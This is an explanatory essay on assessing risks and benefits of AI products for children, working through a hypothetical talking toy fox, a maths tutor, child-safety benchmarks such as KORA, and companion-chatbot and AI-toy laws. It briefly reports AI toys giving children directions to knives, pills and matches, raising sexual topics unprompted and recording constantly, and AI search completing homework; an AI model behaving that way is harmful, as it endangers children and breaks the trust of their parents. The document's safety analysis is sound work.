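Suppose a company wants to sell a toy fox in Britain that runs on a language model. The figures in this example are invented. The fox tells stories, answers questions and remembers what a child said last week. The company hopes to sell 50,000 and expects each child to talk to the fox once a day for about 20 minutes, at home and often with no adult listening.

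ISO recommends a team of at least three people. This team has a toy designer, a nursery teacher and a child psychologist, and only the designer works for the company. They start by considering what children would gain.

| Benefit | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | **Unknown**, though watching children for a day would help | None |
| New words and practice in talking | **Unknown** | Indirect, from reading aloud |
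| Comfort when no adult is free | **Unknown** | None |

"Direct" evidence would come from young children using similar toys, while "indirect" evidence comes from product tests or other activities. **Unknown** means there isn't enough evidence at present to fill in the box.

These benefits could be real. Brookings criticizes the first AI toys but accepts that some might become valuable learning tools. But an audio player can already tell stories and a parent can already answer questions, so the team needs to know what the fox would add.

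The team then lists the hazards, in the standards sense of any source of harm.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood at home | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for using matches, knives or pills | Burns, cuts, poisoning | Could be fatal | **Unknown** | Indirect |
| Sexual conversation | Distress, confusion about what is normal | Serious | **Unknown** | Indirect |
| Recording of private talk | Loss of privacy, fraud using the child's voice | Moderate, hard to reverse | **Unknown** | Indirect |
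| Talk that replaces time with people | Slower social development | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | None |
| Sudden loss of the fox's voice | Grief | Probably mild | **Unknown** | None |

The indirect evidence comes from a 2025 test of four toys by the consumer group PIRG. *SB 867* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) reports that one of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, told testers where to find knives, pills and matches. It said matches were for grown-ups, then explained how to strike one. It also discussed sexual practices, including some it brought up itself. According to Brookings, another toy in the test was always recording.

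The team deals first with the dangers that add nothing to the toy. In 30,000 test conversations, the fox never talked about sex or explained how to use matches. By the statistical rule used earlier for rare events, that still allows a failure rate of up to about:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000 conversations

With 50,000 foxes in use, children would have 18.25 million conversations a year, and up to about 1,800 of them could go badly wrong. To show that the true figure was below one a year, the company would need about 55 million test conversations without a failure. What is said to the fox in those tests would also have to resemble what real four-year-olds say.

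The team therefore redesigns the fox to choose its replies from 4,000 recorded lines, each checked by two people, instead of composing them. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll released in 2015, also picked from thousands of scripted lines. It stored details of conversations and could mention them weeks later, and it left the market over privacy concerns, so the team removes the fox's memory too. These changes reduce the benefit, because the fox can't answer most of the questions a four-year-old asks.

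The rest of the form looks like this:

| Box | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controls | Approved lines only, no memory, a button to hold while talking, no stored recordings, 20 minutes a day at most |
| Evidence that the controls work | Anyone can check the lines; effect on attachment **unknown** |
| Balance of benefit and risk | **Unknown** |
| Decision | No general sale yet; a six-month trial with 400 families from March 2027 |
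| Review date | 1 October 2027, or sooner if the fox breaches a limit |

Half the families in the trial get the fox and half get an audio player with the same stories. If the children with the fox don't learn more words or enjoy the stories more, there is no reason to accept even a small risk of attachment.

A more cautious team could reject the fox without a trial. Common Sense Media advises against AI chatbots for children aged five and under, partly because everyday frustrations, such as a friend who won't share, help them learn to work things out. A trial of the redesigned fox is easier to justify than a trial of the original, but it still needs parents' permission and an ethics board's approval.

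### What to add to the playground form

The playground form leads to a single judgement, so a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh a terrible harm. The form for the toy fox needs a separate box for absolute limits, such as no sexual content and no encouragement of self-harm, which apply however much children like the toy. A chatbot for teenagers can't meet these limits by using only approved lines, because it has to answer whatever they ask. Its maker can't promise that a breach will never happen, but can refuse to treat the product's benefits as a justification for one.

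The form also needs a plan for staged release. A badly designed swing endangers the children in one park, but a company can put the same faulty toy in 50,000 homes in a month. Suppose the fox seriously harms one child in 1,000. The chance of at least one case would be 18% among the first 200 children, and 86% if the company then sold 2,000. At that second stage, about two children would be harmed, compared with about 50 if the company had sold 50,000 at once. Staged release works only if somebody recognises the harm and connects it with the fox.

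Researchers therefore have to follow the same children over time. Parents in the trial could record, for one week each month, how long their child spends with other people. The researchers could visit the families again after two years. Findings from that visit would come too late to inform the first decision to sell the product, but they might be a reason to stop selling it.

Parents, nurseries and doctors need somewhere to report incidents, preferably outside the company. These reports will miss most gradual harm, and they won't give a reliable rate because people don't report children who are fine. But three reports of the same frightening reply are enough to justify an investigation.

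The form also needs a rule about updates. California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs. A company might consider a change of tone too small to count, even if it makes the chatbot much more flattering. It would be safer to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and repeat the full assessment if the results change.

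Finally, the team should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the product. Any breach of an absolute limit means switching off every fox the same day. Gradual harm needs a number. Suppose children's time with other people varies with a standard deviation of 60 minutes a day. With 200 children in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

60 × √(2 ÷ 200) = 6 minutes

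The team could stop the trial if children with the fox spend at least 10 minutes a day less with people than children without it. If the fox had no effect, this rule would still stop the trial by chance about one time in 20. It would stop the trial about 19 times in 20 if the fox reduced time with people by 20 minutes a day, but only one time in five if the reduction were five minutes.

Without such a rule, withdrawal may depend on publicity. In December 2026, Amazon and other retailers removed AI toys from sale after reports of inappropriate behaviour, according to *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season* (Coleman, 2026). Removing a toy from sale does not protect children who already have one, so a withdrawal rule also has to cover toys in use.

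### A homework tutor for fifteen-year-olds

If a school wants to assess a maths tutor, the form is the same but most of the entries change.

| Box | Talking fox | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Home, often with no adult listening | School, with a teacher who sets the work |
| Main benefit | **Unknown** | Better maths, with direct evidence from trials |
| Main gradual harm | Less time with people | Less learning, if students copy answers |
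| When the harm shows | **Unknown** | In the next unaided test |
| Recovery | **Unknown** | Usually possible with more practice |
| Main control | Approved lines | Hints before answers, and a weekly unaided test |
| Decision | Small trial | One term in half the classes |
| Review date | 1 October 2027 | End of term |

The tutor's benefit still depends on its design, as the trials in Turkey and Sierra Leone showed. Two boxes also remain **unknown**: how several years of such help would affect students' ability to work alone, and how often they would talk to the tutor about something other than maths. The second matters because 37% of American tweens and teens in a Common Sense Media survey had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. A fifteen-year-old might well tell a maths tutor about a bad night, so the school should decide beforehand whom the tutor will alert.

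### What KORA and Common Sense Media measure

An assessor can fill in some of the hazard boxes using existing tests. KORA, for example, is a public benchmark that covers 26 risks to children who use text-based AI. One AI model plays a child aged 7 to 17, the model under test replies, and a third model grades the conversation. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average.

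KORA also tests 11 apps as a child would find them, with no extra safety settings. Each app gets 104 conversations, four for each risk. These are enough for a rough overall score but too few to judge any single risk. An app that handled self-harm badly in one conversation out of five would still pass all four about 41% of the time. An average can also hide a serious failure, since an app that encouraged suicide once and did well in the other 103 conversations would score 99%.

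KORA's list of risks doesn't include benefits, although it covers some ways of losing them, such as when a child stops making an effort because the model solves problems so readily. A homework tutor that gave away every answer should therefore score badly, but one that taught fractions very well would get no credit for it. KORA also uses simulated children, so it can show that a chatbot invites attachment but not that any child becomes attached. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* acknowledges that short conversations miss bonds that build slowly, and that a low score isn't proof of harm.

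*SproutBench* (2025) aims more broadly to check whether models support children's healthy cognitive, emotional and social development, which is closer to counting benefits. But a supportive reply doesn't show that a child has benefited, for the same reason that a benchmark can't show that a child is becoming attached.

Common Sense Media's product assessments have something like absolute limits. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) describes one assessment in which researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for 11- and 15-year-olds. Google's AI search features failed all five "Red Lines" for severe harm and did poorly on seven of eight safety principles. They also completed whole homework assignments and gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

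The Red Lines cover only harm. Common Sense Media gives some weight to benefits in its separate advice to parents, which is more lenient about homework than about companionship. It explains why it rejects companionship for anyone under 18, but doesn't estimate what a lonely 17-year-old would lose. Neither tool is of much use to the fox team, because KORA starts at age seven and Common Sense Media advises against any chatbots for four-year-olds.

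### Rules on companion chatbots

The table sorts the main rules by the three approaches used for the climbing frame: eliminating a hazard, reducing a risk, or weighing the risk against the benefit.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Reduction |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | Reduction |
| California SB 867 on toys | Signed; runs from January 2027 to January 2031 | Elimination |
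| New York's AI toy ban | Passed, for five years | Elimination |
| Australia's codes | In force since March 2026 | Elimination of certain content for children |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban in force since February 2025 | Elimination of exploitative systems |
| New EU toy regulation | Adopted; applies from August 2030 | Reduction |
| New York City and Los Angeles school restrictions | Announced in September 2026 | Elimination at school |

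SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind those minors every three hours to take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The reminder is a weak control because a typical user would never see it. The Assembly committee puts average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day. OpenAI praised the law for setting "clear guardrails", while Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, called it "basically a Nothing Burger", Newsday reported.

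From July 2027, companies must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will be useful, but an increase could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned companion chatbots for children unless they could not foreseeably do certain harmful things. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Newsom thought the bill might in effect stop children from using conversational AI at all. He weighed benefits against risks, but he did so once for all products, and nobody had to repeat it for each one.

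SB 1119, the compromise that followed, covers much of what the playground form lacks. Companies that allow child users must assess risks before release and prevent their chatbots from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, flattering excessively or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, children are limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, with no lasting memory or push notifications, though a parent can change these settings. Large companies must pay for independent audits, the first by 2029. Companies must also cite any public benchmarks they consulted and, if they relied on those alone, justify doing so.

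The required assessment covers harms and ways to reduce them, but not benefits. A company must "reasonably mitigate" the risks it finds. The word "reasonably" may allow it to reject a precaution that would ruin a useful product, but nobody has to record what children would lose because of a precaution. The law also counts psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". If courts take that to mean a typical child, a company could overlook harm that falls mainly on isolated children, who may be the most vulnerable.

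The time limits are also less well founded than a playground's limit on fall height. Researchers haven't shown that harm begins at two hours or ruled out harm at one. Parents may assume that any use within the default limit is safe.

OpenAI supported SB 1119 because the bill combined protections with "continued access to useful AI tools", according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records that trade associations thought the bill too prescriptive, and that one said it would burden startups disproportionately. A children's advocacy institute thought the Assembly's companion bill didn't go far enough.

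The two California laws also seem to leave a gap. SB 1119 removes SB 243's specific duties towards minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of its own duties don't start until July. In between, companies would still need a suicide protocol, but neither law would require them to remind children to take a break.

Australia's codes focus on content. Medianet explains that companies whose companion chatbots can produce sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material must either confirm that a user is at least 18 before giving access to that material or stop the chatbot from producing it. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). The regulator, eSafety, argues in *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* that children have long had similar protections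 in the physical world.

This approach makes sense for material that adds nothing to a child's use of a chatbot. But content rules, like the companies' own filters, can miss a child's growing dependence on the chatbot. eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) says enforcement targets systemic failures rather than single incidents, so one terrible reply might not lead to a penalty.

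Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Brookings describes the Act as banning voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour, but Article 5 doesn't mention toys, so they are an example of what the ban could cover. It could also cover an AI companion that pressures a lonely child to keep talking, but a regulator would first have to show that significant harm was likely, which is the hardest thing to prove.

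### Rules on AI toys

From January 2027 until 2031, California will ban the manufacture and sale of toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It would almost certainly apply to the original fox, but might not apply to the redesigned one, which has no memory.

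Supporters describe the ban as a pause. Children Now, its sponsor, said the ban would allow time to write safety standards, and California's paediatricians argued that children shouldn't be a "testing ground". Some advocates also distrust the toys' makers. One, quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* (2026), said "we cannot rely on corporations" to judge the toys' safety.

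The organised opposition was mostly about legal risk. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy was too vague. Retailers wanted to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final law doesn't include that condition.

New York has banned making and selling AI toys for five years, according to TechRadar's *‘There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children’*. A more basic problem with the law is that it sets an end date without requiring any research before then, so in 2031 legislators could face the same blank boxes as the fox team. While a bill to ban chatbot toys was pending there, the Toy Association's *AI in Toys* said the bill would also set up a committee after four years to study long-term effects on children. That would be better than nothing, but after four years without sales, the committee would have few local children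 to study.

No federal standard covers the AI inside a toy. Senator Duckworth's office (2026) says that CPSC, the US product safety regulator, told Congress it lacks explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm. The *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026*, which a Senate committee approved in August, would order a study of AI toys, followed by a plan from CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission. The study would cover both protecting children from risks and improving their "physical, mental, and educational outcomes", which is the closest any of the toy measures comes to weighing risks against benefits. A rival House bill, which Congressman Blake Moore's office (2026) announced in April, would ban chatbots in toys.

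The new EU toy regulation requires manufacturers to include mental health in the safety assessment they make before selling a toy. This fills the gap that CPSC described, but manufacturers have until August 2030 to comply, and no equivalent of the drop test yet exists for harm to mental health.

### School restrictions

New York City and Los Angeles announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

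The Turkish trial supports this sort of restriction, while the Sierra Leone trial counts against it, at least where teachers build AI into lessons. A school ban also can't stop students from using chatbots at home, so it may remove only the use that teachers supervise.

A district could instead ban general chatbots and allow tutors that have passed an assessment like the one above. One of California's new laws also lets families opt out of school laptops (Education Week, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). That respects parents' judgement, but a student who opts out may need another way to do the same work.
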